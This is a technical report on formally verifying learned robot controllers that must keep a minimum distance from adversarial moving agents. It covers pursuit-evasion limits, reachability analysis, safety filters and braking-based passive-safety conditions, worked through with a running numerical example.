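# Formal verification of learned controllers that keep a minimum separation from adversarial moving agents

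## The robot, the adversary and what a proof of separation says

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case its model allows. Engineers first used it on circuits and software, and since the late 2010s they have also applied it to robots controlled by neural networks. This report covers the requirement of minimum separation, which means that a mobile robot must always stay at least a distance D from another moving agent. That agent may be a pedestrian looking at a phone or a machine that somebody is deliberately steering at the robot. To cover both cases, a proof assumes nothing about the agent's intentions, only physical limits such as a top speed, and allows any behavior within those limits. Such an agent is usually called an "adversary", whether or not it means any harm.

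Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, lists the machines for which this matters: self-driving cars, delivery robots on pavements and in hospital corridors, and cleaning and warehouse robots that work beside people. One way to steer them is a learned velocity policy, a neural network that maps what the robot observes to a commanded velocity. Engineers train it by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or by having it copy an expert, so they don't have to write planning rules by hand. Unless something else protects the robot, its safety then depends on how well the training carries over to the place where the robot works, as Derajić notes.

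### The control cycle

The robot repeats a short cycle. Its sensors and software estimate where the other agent is and how it is moving, the network turns those estimates into a velocity, and the motors hold that velocity for a fixed time, the sampling period T. In the simulations of *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), for instance, a policy trained by reinforcement learning issues five commands a second, and the simulator holds each one for four steps of 0.05 seconds. The robot cannot react between observations. An adversary that turns just after an observation can therefore move for almost a full period before the robot responds, and a proof of separation has to account for that movement.

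One numerical example runs through everything that follows.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's top speed | V_R | 1.0 m/s |
| Adversary's top speed | V_A | 0.6 m/s |
| Minimum separation | D | 1.0 m |
| Sampling period | T | 0.5 s |
| Robot's acceleration, where inertia matters | A | up to 1 m/s² |
| Robot's braking, where inertia matters | B | 2 m/s² |

Both agents are points on an open floor, so D has to include the size of their bodies. In the basic version, the robot sets its velocity directly, so a new command takes effect at once, in any direction. The last two rows apply only where the text says that inertia matters.

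In one period the robot covers up to 0.5 m and the adversary up to 0.3 m, so the gap can shrink by 0.8 m before the robot observes again. If the gap is 1.5 m, the network commands full speed straight at the adversary, and the adversary heads straight for the robot at full speed, only 0.7 m remains at the end of the period. A single command has then violated the separation requirement. If the network commands 0.4 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s, the gap at the end of the period is exactly 1.0 m.

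### Why good test results do not rule out a bad command

A feedforward network is a fixed chain of arithmetic. Each layer, in the definition that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use, multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of offsets b and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. In a ReLU network (for "rectified linear unit") that function replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone, so a layer computes

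max(0, W x + b).

Training sets W and b for every layer. They don't change afterward, so the same observation always produces the same command. As long as the same units are above zero, the command is a linear function of the observation. The slope changes where a unit switches on or off, so the whole policy is piecewise linear and can have a great many pieces.

A low test loss says that the commands are close to the desired ones on average over the test samples. That leaves room for a very bad command on a very small patch. Three units are enough to make one. Let d be the gap in metres, and take

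200 · [max(0, d − 1.500) − 2 · max(0, d − 1.505) + max(0, d − 1.510)].

This expression is zero for every gap outside the centimetre between 1.50 and 1.51 m, and inside it rises to 1. If we add it, as a speed toward the adversary in m/s, to a perfect policy that would have stood still there, the robot drives at the adversary at full speed when the gap is 1.505 m. Its behaviour outside that centimetre is unchanged. Over test gaps spread evenly from 1 to 11 m, the mean squared error rises by about 0.0003, and a thousand random tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing the centimetre. Training is unlikely to produce so neat a spike, but a low average loss does not rule one out. Derajić makes the same point about learned safety functions, whose loss at sampled states guarantees nothing about the states between them.

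Simulating the whole encounter is a better test than checking single commands, but it runs into the same difficulty. The best evidence comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn commands. An early prototype compressed its very large decision table into 45 ReLU networks, each with six layers of fifty units. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions to the situations that lead to them. They usually found, within a minute, a starting position from which the networks bring the aircraft within 500 feet of an intruder at the same altitude, even when the sensors are perfect and the intruder flies in a straight line.

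They then tested whether random simulation would have found the problem, running one hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of two kinds of encounter. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 unsafe runs on average. When they were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, or seven unsafe runs in 150 million. At least 93 of those hundred batches therefore contained none, and a team that ran only one batch would very probably have found no unsafe runs. The few failures found were also unrepresentative, because the system's own aircraft flew at 343 feet per second or less in all of them, while the backward search found a collision at 964.

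Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) note in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that testing and simulation can discover bugs but cannot show that there are none. Testing is still useful because a proof is about a model, and only tests on a real robot can reveal that the model is wrong.

### The claim to be proved

Write r(t) for the robot's position at time t and a(t) for the adversary's. The claim is:

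for every permitted start, for every adversary motion a(·) that never exceeds V_A, and for every time t ≥ 0, the distance ‖r(t) − a(t)‖ is at least D.

Here r(t) is the robot's path when the network, with its weights fixed, responds to the adversary in each cycle. The claim covers the closed loop formed by the policy, the robot's motion and the adversary's motion, not just the network.

The claim fixes the policy first, then quantifies over every motion the speed limit allows the adversary. It therefore covers an adversary that has a copy of the network and can compute each command in advance, because any path it picks is already included. The phrase "every permitted start" excludes starts that are already too close, as well as inevitable collision states, from which the adversary can force a collision whatever the robot does.

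Some published proofs have this form. Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles move arbitrarily below a known top speed, but their guarantee for moving obstacles is weaker than permanent separation. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) let the other car on a single-lane road switch at any moment to any acceleration its engine and brakes permit.

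Many similar-sounding results prove something weaker. Often they fix the other agent's policy and show that, from every permitted start, the distance stays at least D if the agent follows that policy. Bak and Tran's aircraft study assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) assumes a particular law of pursuit, so its guarantee does not cover a pursuer that follows a different one. Bak and Tran found a collision with a straight-flying intruder. This refutes the adversarial claim too, because an adversary could choose to fly straight. They also proved that a version of the system with rounded inputs is safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 feet per second or more, but this proof does not cover an intruder that turns.

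The other substitute is statistical evidence that the distance stayed at least D in a high share of sampled runs. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* evaluates each combination of policy, filter and scene over 100 trials, which is a sensible number for comparing methods but weak evidence of separation. Even if all 100 runs keep the distance, the true failure rate could still be almost 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That rate also applies only to the tester's own mix of starts and motions, and an adversary may pick a rare motion that breaks the separation.

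*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot policies, observes that formal guarantees hold only where the criteria, the state estimates and the assumptions about dynamics represent the task accurately. In the running example, even a correct proof no longer applies if the adversary can actually reach 0.7 m/s or the robot misjudges the gap by 20 cm.

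### Basic terms

An *invariant* is a property of the state that, once true, stays true at every later time. It is what makes a proof for unlimited time possible. Prebet and colleagues illustrate it with a toy car on a line, at position p, which must keep p above zero, sets its velocity v directly and gets a new command at least every T seconds. Allow only commands with p + Tv > 0. If p is positive at the start of a cycle, it is positive throughout the cycle and at its end, hence also at the start of the next one, and so on without limit. The running example works in the same way. Let u be the speed at which the command takes the robot toward the adversary, and allow a command only if

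d − T (u + V_A) ≥ D.

Then "the gap is at least 1.0 m" is an invariant. A permitted command always exists, because the robot can drive directly away from the adversary at 1.0 m/s and widen the gap by at least 0.2 m per period.

The *safe set* contains the states from which the robot can keep the requirement for ever, whatever the adversary does within its limits. It describes what is possible for the robot, so a badly trained network can still take the robot out of it. In the running example, if the robot sets its velocity directly and the floor is open, the safe set is every state with a gap of at least 1.0 m. If the robot has inertia, a state can meet the requirement and still be outside the safe set. This happens when a robot moving at 1.0 m/s is 1.2 m from an adversary that is coming to meet it at 0.6 m/s. Even under full braking at 2 m/s², the gap falls below 1.0 m after about 0.14 seconds,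 and in that time an equally hard swerve would shift the robot sideways by less than two centimetres.

A *reachable set* contains every state the closed loop can be in after a given time. After one period the adversary can be anywhere in a disc of radius 0.3 m around its last observed position; after ten seconds without a new observation the radius is 6 m. If no reachable state up to some time has a gap below D, separation holds up to that time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes computing reachable sets forward from the starting states or backward from the forbidden ones, as the aircraft study did. Forward calculations normally stop at a time limit, and Teuber and colleagues object that a guarantee lasting seconds is often too short for a machine that runs all day.

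A *network verifier* is a program that takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. Unless it runs out of time, it either proves that the output condition holds for every input that meets the input condition or returns a counterexample. In the yearly comparison of these tools, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points and a wrong answer loses 150. For the running example, a query could be whether the commanded forward speed is zero or less for every gap from 1.3 to 1.4 m with the adversary straight ahead. The verifier checks single commands and does not model motion. Bak and Tran give the standard illustration, a much-studied property that the aircraft networks command a turn when an intruder is dead ahead and approaching. An aircraft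 whose network satisfies this property can still fly into the intruder, because the property leaves out how the aircraft responds and what the next command will be.

A *safety filter* is a component that checks each command at run time and replaces it when it would break the requirement.

### Two ways to a guarantee

Filtering the commands is the more common approach. The proof then concerns the filter and the motion of the two agents, so the network can be arbitrarily large and opaque. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a filter on a real robot that lowers the forward speed as an obstacle gets nearer and sets it to zero at a critical distance, whether the command came from a conventional planner or a learned policy. This rule makes sense for a wall but would fail against the adversary of the running example. If the robot stops at a gap of 1.3 m,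 it loses its separation once the adversary has walked toward it for more than half a second. Stopping in time secures only passive safety, meaning that the robot is at rest if a collision happens. A filter can be trusted to maintain separation only if there is a proof that it always has an adequate command to fall back on.

The alternative is to verify the network itself by showing that every command it can issue inside an invariant respects a rule such as the inequality above. The robot then needs no filter for that property, which helps where no obvious fallback exists. However, the check requires heavy computation, applies to only one set of weights and must be repeated after any retraining. It may also find violations. When Prebet and colleagues checked a network trained to drive behind another car this way, the verifier returned more than 14,900 regions of counterexamples.

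Developers often combine the two, and the same mathematics can serve both. Prebet and colleagues use one proof about the motion of the cars to derive a single formula that defines which commands are safe in each state. They use the formula to overrule commands at run time, to restrict the network to its safe options, and as the property that the verifier must prove. A filter can cover the regions where the verifier finds counterexamples. A run-time monitor is useful even for a network that passes verification, since it can detect when the other agent moves in a way the model had ruled out.

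## Deciding which separation guarantee is possible

Some separation requirements are impossible for any controller to meet. The limits depend on speeds, turning circles, the floor plan and the number of adversaries, so a team can work them out before it trains a network.

### Speed on an open floor

Suppose the robot sets its velocity directly and drives at full speed away from the adversary's last observed position. After s seconds it is V_R s farther from that position, and the adversary has moved at most V_A s from it. The gap is therefore at least

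d + (V_R − V_A) s.

If the robot is at least as fast as the adversary, it can keep the gap from falling below its starting value, even between observations. It can repeat this in every period, so on an open floor it can maintain a separation of D forever if the starting gap is at least D.

A faster adversary only has to head for the robot at top speed. The robot can move away at V_R at most, so the gap shrinks by at least V_A − V_R every second whatever the robot does. If the adversary can reach 1.5 m/s instead of 0.6 m/s and starts 3 m away, full retreat delays the breach by

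(3 − 1)/(1.5 − 1.0) = 4 s,

and no policy can delay it longer. Each extra metre of starting gap buys two more seconds.

The comparison depends on an accurate figure for the adversary's top speed. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) models a pedestrian crossing a road who can move at up to 2 m/s in one direction. No controller can guarantee that a robot limited to 1.0 m/s will stay separated from that pedestrian permanently. The running example's adversary speed limit of 0.6 m/s fits a slow machine with a limited motor better than a person.

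### Walls, crowds and turning circles

A robot can keep its separation by retreating only while it has room to retreat. Suppose it is in a dead-end corridor 1.8 m wide and the adversary walks in along the middle. The robot cannot get past without breaking the separation, because it would have at most 0.9 m on either side. If the adversary starts 6 m from the end wall, it breaks the separation within ten seconds, and a robot ten times as fast could not prevent this.

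In a well-known puzzle, a lion and a man move in a closed disc, which has no dead ends. Both are points with the same top speed, and the question is whether the lion can catch the man. Bollobás, Leader and Walters (2009), in *Lion and Man*, recount the long-accepted answer that it can. The lion starts at the centre and stays on the line from the centre to the man. If the man runs along the edge, the lion catches him in the time he takes to run a quarter of the circle.

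In 1952 Besicovitch showed that the man should take straight steps instead of running along the edge. Each step is at right angles to the line from him to the centre, on the side away from the lion. By Pythagoras, a step of length t takes him from distance r to distance √(r² + t²) from the centre. If the step lengths are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their sum is infinite, so he can keep running for ever, but the sum of their squares is finite, so with a small enough first step he never reaches the edge.

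Besicovitch's strategy does not help a robot that needs a fixed separation. A lion that runs straight at the man gets arbitrarily close to him, so no separation D above zero can be guaranteed against an equally fast adversary in a round room. The strategy also requires decisions at ever shorter intervals. If the robot moves at 1.0 m/s and decides every half second, the square of its distance from the centre grows by 0.25 m² per step, so a robot that starts at the centre of a room with a 10 m radius hits the wall after 200 seconds. A robot with a minimum turning radius is even worse off, because Bollobás and colleagues report that Croft proved the lion can catch a man whose path has bounded curvature.

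The robot's extra speed helps if the room is large enough. In the running example, the adversary can aim for the point that lies in the same direction from the centre as the robot but 0.59 times as far out. That point moves at no more than 0.59 m/s, so the adversary can catch up with it and stay on it. The gap between the adversary and the robot is then 0.41 times the robot's distance from the centre. Repeating the argument with factors approaching 0.6 shows that the robot cannot guarantee 1.0 m in a round room unless it can get at least 2.5 m from the centre. A better adversary strategy may defeat the robot in a somewhat larger room too.

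Several adversaries together can block an agent's escape. On an open floor, lions as fast as the man can catch him if and only if he starts inside the polygon they span. Chernous'ko proved in 1976 that a man who is even slightly faster can evade any finite number of lions. *Escaping an Infinitude of Lions* (Abrahamsen, Holm and colleagues, 2020) extends this to infinitely many. The man runs around any lion that gets close, then returns to his course. However, he can't choose the distance he keeps. The proof makes it small enough for the detours to fit together, and the time between his decisions shrinks toward zero as the number of lions grows.

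A crowd that closes in can therefore make it impossible for a robot to keep a fixed separation D. Sixteen people spaced evenly on a circle of 5 m radius stand 1.95 m apart. If they all walk inward, a robot in the middle cannot leave without coming within 0.98 m of somebody, however fast it moves.

Turning limits can work in the robot's favor. In the homicidal chauffeur game, which Rufus Isaacs devised in the early 1950s, a driver tries to run down a slower pedestrian who can change direction instantly. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2025) restates the rules. The car has constant speed and a limited turning rate, and it wins if it gets within a given capture radius. If D is the capture radius, ρ the car's minimum turning radius and m the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, Isaacs's solution lets the car win from every start when

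D/ρ > √(1 − m²) + m · arcsin(m) − 1.

If the robot is the pedestrian, moving at 1.0 m/s, and the adversary is the car, moving at 1.5 m/s, the right-hand side is 0.232. The adversary can always force the gap below 1.0 m if its turning radius is less than about 4.3 m. If the radius is larger, the robot can dodge forever from some starting positions by stepping aside late enough that the adversary overshoots. In Isaacs's game the pedestrian reacts instantly, but this adversary travels 0.75 m between observations, so a real robot would need more room than the formula gives. The result also doesn't cover an adversary that can reverse.

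If the robot cannot turn sharply, a speed advantage no longer guarantees separation. *On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game* (Exarchos, Tsiotras and Pachter, 2014) studies an agile pursuer and an evader with constant speed and a minimum turning radius. A faster pursuer always wins, and a slower one still wins if it starts within a limited region around the evader, whose boundary the paper derives in closed form. The evader's best response is always a hard turn away.

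For a robot that travels at 1.0 m/s, cannot stop and has a turning radius of 1 m, the region extends about 2.7 m straight ahead. An adversary that starts just inside that distance can break the separation in about 1.6 seconds by walking a metre in a straight line, even if the robot turns as hard as it can. Exarchos and colleagues chose a fully agile pursuer partly because the evader would otherwise have to know exactly how sharply the pursuer can turn and measure its heading continuously.

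### States from which a breach is inevitable

The term "inevitable collision state" comes from *Inevitable collision states*, a 2004 paper by Fraichard and Asama. When the requirement is a minimum separation D, any gap smaller than D counts as a collision. In the dead-end corridor, every state with the adversary between the robot and the exit is an inevitable collision state.

Inertia creates more states from which a collision is inevitable. *The region of inevitable collision*, part of a motion planning textbook, notes that the region made up of these states grows with the square of the speed, as braking distance does. For a robot without inertia among fixed obstacles, the region is no larger than the obstacles.

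When the obstacle is an adversary, the definition must also specify what the obstacle knows about the robot's future motion. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (Sah, Banday and Keshavan, 2026) considers obstacles with limited acceleration and turning rate. In that paper, a state is an inevitable collision state if, for every control signal the robot could apply from then on, some permitted obstacle motion leads to a collision. The obstacle can therefore choose its path with full knowledge of the robot's plan, so a guarantee against it also holds against less informed obstacles with the same limits.

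In a closed room, though, this definition can leave no safe states. If the robot fixes its whole path in advance and never leaves the room, it must keep returning to some spot, or arbitrarily close to it. An adversary that knows the path can walk to that spot at a tenth of the robot's speed and wait. Every state in the room then counts as an inevitable collision state, even though a robot that watched the adversary could steer around it.

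Derajić makes a milder assumption, common in the theory of such games, that the adversary may react at once to what the robot does but cannot anticipate it. If two robot control signals agree up to some moment, the adversary's responses must agree up to that moment too. This assumption suits a trained network better. An adversary with a copy of the network can predict the command in any situation, but the situations depend partly on the adversary's own moves, so the robot has no fixed path to exploit.

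For a robot that holds each command for a period T, the corresponding rule is that the adversary sees the current command before choosing its own motion. Stating the order of moves also matters mathematically. Bollobás and colleagues found that in some spaces, the lion and the man both have winning strategies when both can react instantly.

### The value of a state

Once the rules are fixed, whether permanent separation is possible from a state x depends on a single value, V(x). Let g(x) be the margin in state x, meaning the gap minus D. Then V(x) is the smallest margin that occurs from x onward when the robot plays optimally to maximize that minimum and the adversary plays optimally to minimize it. Permanent separation is possible from the states with V(x) ≥ 0, which form the safe set.

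If the game lasts for a limited time, V also depends on the time t and satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. In the form that Derajić uses, it is

min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w), g(x) − V } = 0,

with V = g at the end. Here u is the robot's command, w is the adversary's, and f is the rate at which the state changes. The max-min term is the fastest rate at which the robot can raise the value against the adversary's best reply. The term g(x) − V ensures that the value never exceeds the present margin.

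On the open floor, one can solve this by hand. The state is the robot's position relative to the adversary, and the max-min term equals (V_R − V_A) times the length of ∇V. For the adversary at 1.5 m/s, V = d − D − 0.5 s with s seconds left. At a gap of 3 m, V reaches zero when s is 4, which matches the four seconds found earlier. For the adversary at 0.6 m/s, V = d − D however long the game lasts.

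When the robot holds its commands for a period, a recursion takes the place of the equation. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write it as

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_w V(f(x, u, w)) },

where f now gives the state one period later. To solve it, start with V₀ = g, put that into the right-hand side to get V₁, and repeat. V_k(x) is the smallest margin over the next k periods under best play. The recursion looks only at the ends of periods, so a proof has to add an allowance for any dip in between.

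In the dead-end corridor example, the adversary now matches the robot's 1.0 m/s. The corridor is divided into half-metre cells so that each agent can move one cell or stay put in each period. The state has two variables, the robot's distance from the end wall and the gap. For a gap of 2.0 m, the first steps give these values, in metres.

| Robot's distance from the end wall | V₀ | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
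| 0 m | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At the wall, the robot can do no better than stay where it is. The adversary then moves one cell closer, which reduces the gap to 1.5 m and the margin to 0.5 m, so V₁ at the wall is 0.5. A robot half a metre from the wall can retreat once, so its V₁ remains 1.0. That retreat puts it at the wall, where V₁ is 0.5, so its V₂ is 0.5.

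The drop in value spreads outward by one cell per step. By V₃ the value is negative when the robot is at the wall, so the adversary can force a breach within 1.5 seconds. With enough steps every entry turns negative, so a dead end of any length contains no safe states against this adversary. On an open floor with the same speeds, V₁ equals V₀ everywhere. If one step changes no values, later steps won't either, so that single step proves permanent separation.

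The size of the grid limits this method. A grid with N points for each of n state variables has Nⁿ cells, so each extra variable multiplies the computation and memory by N. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solves a pursuit game with four variables and 31 points for each, about 920,000 cells, in 16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor. Engineers have typically spent minutes to hours solving such problems, then reused the stored result even if the surroundings changed. But even with the faster solver, each extra variable still multiplies the number of cells by N. At 31 points per variable, eight variables need about 850 billion cells, or 3.4 terabytes at four bytes each.

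The running example exceeds eight variables once the robot and two adversaries all have inertia. On an open floor without inertia, the robot and one adversary need only two variables, for their relative position. If the robot has inertia, its velocity adds two more. If the adversary has inertia as well, the total is six, and a second adversary of the same kind brings it to ten. Neural approximations of V can handle more variables, but they lose the guarantee that comes with solving the equation. Sah and colleagues instead settle for a smaller safe set that has a formula.

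Even with few variables, a grid solution only approximates the true V, converging to it as the grid gets finer. A proof based on any one grid must therefore allow for error near V = 0. A good way to check a solver is to run it on a game with a known answer. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses the game of two cars, in which both players have a minimum turning radius. Merz worked out the boundary of that game's capture region in 1972.

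### Choosing the requirement

Permanent separation is a realistic requirement if V is non-negative at every starting state the robot will face. It also relies most heavily on the assumptions about the adversary. The limits on speed and turning must hold for every agent the robot meets, for as long as the robot operates. The assumed number of agents and the map must also be correct. Permanent separation is realistic in the running example with one adversary at 0.6 m/s on an open floor, but such cases are not typical. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, which computes safe sets numerically, concludes that permanent safety is not possible in general and achieves it in two special cases.

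A team whose safe set is too small can enlarge it by assuming a less capable adversary. In Hu's method, the robot adjusts this assumption as it runs. It estimates whether the other agent is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, who can move at up to 8 m/s, and ignores the motions of any type whose probability falls below a threshold (0.2 in the example). This makes the robot less cautious, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate of the agent's type. In Hu's simulation, an adversarial opponent learned to move so ambiguously that the robot had trouble identifying its type in time. An opponent could also behave like a pedestrian until the robot ruled out the faster type, and then speed up.

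A robot can still keep its separation from a faster adversary for a fixed time if the starting gap is large enough. The speed limit has to hold only for that time. On an open floor, keeping separation for ten seconds from an adversary moving at 1.5 m/s requires a starting gap of 1.0 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 m. Requiring separation for a fixed time makes sense if something ends the encounter, for instance if the robot can get through a door by then.

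The time left on a fixed-time guarantee decreases as the pursuit continues. A robot guaranteed four seconds of separation from a starting gap of 3 m has three guaranteed seconds left after one second. Even a guarantee for every finite time can fall short of a permanent one. In an example from Bollobás and colleagues, a man flees an equally fast lion from a junction of dead-end corridors of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, without limit. For any time limit, he can choose a corridor long enough to avoid capture until then, but the lion will eventually catch him there.

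If neither kind of separation can be guaranteed, the requirement can cover the robot's own conduct instead, usually as passive safety, which still allows the adversary to walk into a robot at rest. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), the robot must brake or change lane once the gap shrinks to the sum of its own braking distance, the distance the adversary can cover at top speed while the robot brakes, and a further allowance. The adversary's speed limit has to hold only while the robot is braking, and the adversary may be faster than the robot.

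## Stopping and other fallbacks when separation cannot be kept

The network will eventually propose a command that the robot must not carry out, and a fallback must then take over. The fallback may be a single action, such as braking, or a second controller. Engineers have to choose it before they write any rule for accepting commands, because the rule depends on it. If the fallback is to brake to a standstill, a command is acceptable only if the robot could follow it for a full control period and then still brake in time, wherever the adversary had moved by then.

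If the robot applies this rule in every period, it can always fall back on braking, provided it starts in a state from which braking works. It accepts a command only after establishing that braking will still work at the end of the period, so it can brake if the next command fails the test.

### Braking to a standstill

Braking ensures passive safety, which means that the robot is stationary if a collision occurs. Mitsch and colleagues proved passive safety for ground robots in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. Their model robot drives forward along circular arcs. It may brake at any time, but it may accelerate or choose a new arc only if its distance from obstacles exceeds a certain threshold. Obstacles may change course any number of times between the robot's decisions, provided they stay within a known top speed.

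The theorem therefore covers any adversary, including one faster than the robot, and a further theorem covers any number of adversaries. This means a robot can be passively safe in many pursuits and crowds where permanent separation is impossible.

In the symbols of the running example, with s for the robot's current speed, the gap must exceed

s²/(2B) + V_A s/B + (A/B + 1) · (A T²/2 + T (s + V_A)).

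The worst case is a head-on approach in which the robot has just begun to accelerate, cannot react for a full period T, and then brakes. At s = 1.0 m/s, the parts are as follows.

| Term | What it allows for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s²/(2B) | The robot's braking distance from its current speed | 0.25 m |
| V_A s/B | The adversary's approach during that braking | 0.30 m |
| A T²/2 + T (s + V_A) | One period of closing before the robot can react | 0.925 m |
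| A/B times the previous row | Longer braking, because the robot has gained speed | 0.4625 m |

The total is 1.9375 m. To keep the arithmetic simple, Mitsch and colleagues measure the gap separately along the x and y axes and require at least one to exceed this distance. If the adversary is on the diagonal, the straight-line gap has to be as much as 2.74 m.

The proof for unlimited time uses the invariant that, while the robot is moving, the gap exceeds a smaller distance, s²/(2B) + V_A s/B, which is 0.55 m at 1.0 m/s. Under full braking, s falls by B every second, so this distance shrinks at the rate s + V_A. The gap cannot shrink faster than that, so if the invariant holds when braking begins, it holds until the robot stops. The larger distance of 1.94 m ensures that the invariant still holds after one more period of driving. Mitsch and colleagues wrote a 12-line proof script, which KeYmaera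 X expanded into about 52,000 elementary steps and checked in under five minutes.

Working out the proof also exposed a gap in the dynamic window algorithm, the 1997 navigation method on which the model builds. The algorithm allows any speed from which the robot can stop before the nearest obstacle, but the original rule ignores reaction time. In the running example, it would let the robot drive at 1.0 m/s just over 0.25 m from a wall, although the robot travels 0.5 m before its next decision.

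For the robot of the running example, 1.94 m is more than necessary, because a robot already at its top speed of 1.0 m/s cannot accelerate. Mitsch and colleagues proved a refined condition that uses the commanded acceleration instead of A. Under this condition, the robot needs a gap of 1.35 m to hold 1.0 m/s for another period. The refined condition suits a learned policy better, since a network can command anything between full braking and full acceleration.

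The formula in the proved condition is a more reliable source of minimum distances for passive safety than the paper's table, which repeats the distances for stationary obstacles. For a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 m/s, with braking at 1 m/s² and a period of 0.05 seconds, the table lists 0.61 m, but the formula gives 1.70 m.

These distances only keep the gap between two points above zero. In the running example, D includes the size of both bodies, so the robot should be at rest by the time the gap falls to 1.0 m. This adds 1.0 m to each distance, giving 2.94 m with full acceleration and 2.35 m at constant speed.

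### Room for the other agent, and room for error

A robot can comply with passive safety and still stop right in front of somebody who has no time to react. Passive-friendly safety prevents this by adding V_A²/(2b) + τV_A to the required gap, where b is the other agent's braking deceleration and τ its reaction time. Mitsch and colleagues proved that the robot always leaves this much room, and that an agent braking in a straight line can then stop without contact. They did not let the agent swerve, because a robot should not force a car out of its lane. The extra room helps a pedestrian who looks up from a phone in time, but not if somebody is steering a machine at the robot.

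Other variants allow for errors in the robot's own measurements of position and speed, or for unreliable brakes. The position variant adds the largest possible error to the distance. The speed variant replaces s with the measured speed plus the largest error, and the brake variant replaces B with the weakest possible braking. The table gives the results for the running example, again with full acceleration and a gap that must stay above zero.

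| Case | Assumed figures | Required gap at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Passive safety | As before | 1.94 m |
| Passive-friendly safety | Other agent reacts within 0.5 s and brakes at 2 m/s² | 2.33 m |
| Uncertain position | Error of up to 0.2 m | 2.14 m |
| Uncertain speed | Error of up to 0.1 m/s | 2.10 m |
| Unreliable brakes | As little as half the braking force | 2.95 m |

With these figures, a slippery floor adds far more to the required separation than a poor sensor does. Mitsch and colleagues proved the variants one at a time, so a robot with several of these problems needs a combined condition and a new proof. An earlier version of their paper also lists a condition with an extra margin for sensors that fail intermittently.

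All error bounds have to be hard limits. If a team uses a statistical bound, such as a range that contains 95 per cent of position errors, the theorem gives only a probability of safety.

### What stopping leaves to the adversary

If the robot stops with exactly the required separation of 1.0 m, an adversary moving at 0.6 m/s can close the gap in about 1.7 seconds, and passive safety still holds. How much this matters depends on the damage a collision would do. A person who walks into a small parked robot may be bruised, whereas a heavy machine could wreck the robot.

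The adversary can also immobilise the robot without touching it. At s = 0, the full-acceleration formula requires a gap of 0.64 m, or 1.64 m if the robot must be at rest before D is breached. An adversary that stands 1.5 m in front of the robot can therefore keep it parked indefinitely. In the basic model the robot is not even allowed to drive away, because the condition ignores direction. Mitsch and colleagues proved that the robot can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection, but for the intersection they had to assume that the other agent never drops below a minimum speed, because an unrestricted agent could block the way.

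Industrial safety standards accept the same limits on what stopping can do. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, defines a protective separation distance, and ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot installations, has taken over the idea. The robot has to stop before a person can reach it. The distance is the sum of

- the person's travel while the robot reacts and stops,
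- the robot's own travel during its reaction time,
- the robot's stopping distance,
- an allowance for how far somebody can reach into the monitored area before the sensors respond, and
- the position errors of the person and the robot.

At constant speed, the first three items form the same sum as in the refined condition of Mitsch and colleagues, except for the assumed speed of the other agent. If an installation does not measure how fast people move, designers following the technical specification assume 1.6 m/s straight toward the robot. In the running example, reacting and stopping take one second in total, so replacing 0.6 m/s with 1.6 m/s adds 1 m to the 1.35 m, before the last two allowances are included. The 1.6 m/s figure is a convention about how people walk in factories, so the calculated distance is too short if someone runs faster than that.

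### Retreating, finishing a plan and learned evasion

On an open floor, a robot that can outrun the adversary does better to back away than to stay stopped. Suppose it is driving at 1.0 m/s toward an adversary that approaches head-on. It brakes to a stop in half a second, during which the gap shrinks by 0.55 m. It then accelerates backward at 1 m/s² and matches the adversary's speed after 0.6 seconds, while the gap shrinks by another 0.18 m. After that the gap grows. The choice of fallback therefore changes how large the gap must be for the robot to accept a command to hold 1.0 m/s for another period.

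| Fallback | What it secures | Gap required |
|---|---|---|
| Brake to a standstill | At rest before the gap reaches zero | 1.35 m |
| Brake to a standstill | At rest before the gap falls below 1.0 m | 2.35 m |
| Brake, then back away | Gap never below 1.0 m | 2.53 m |

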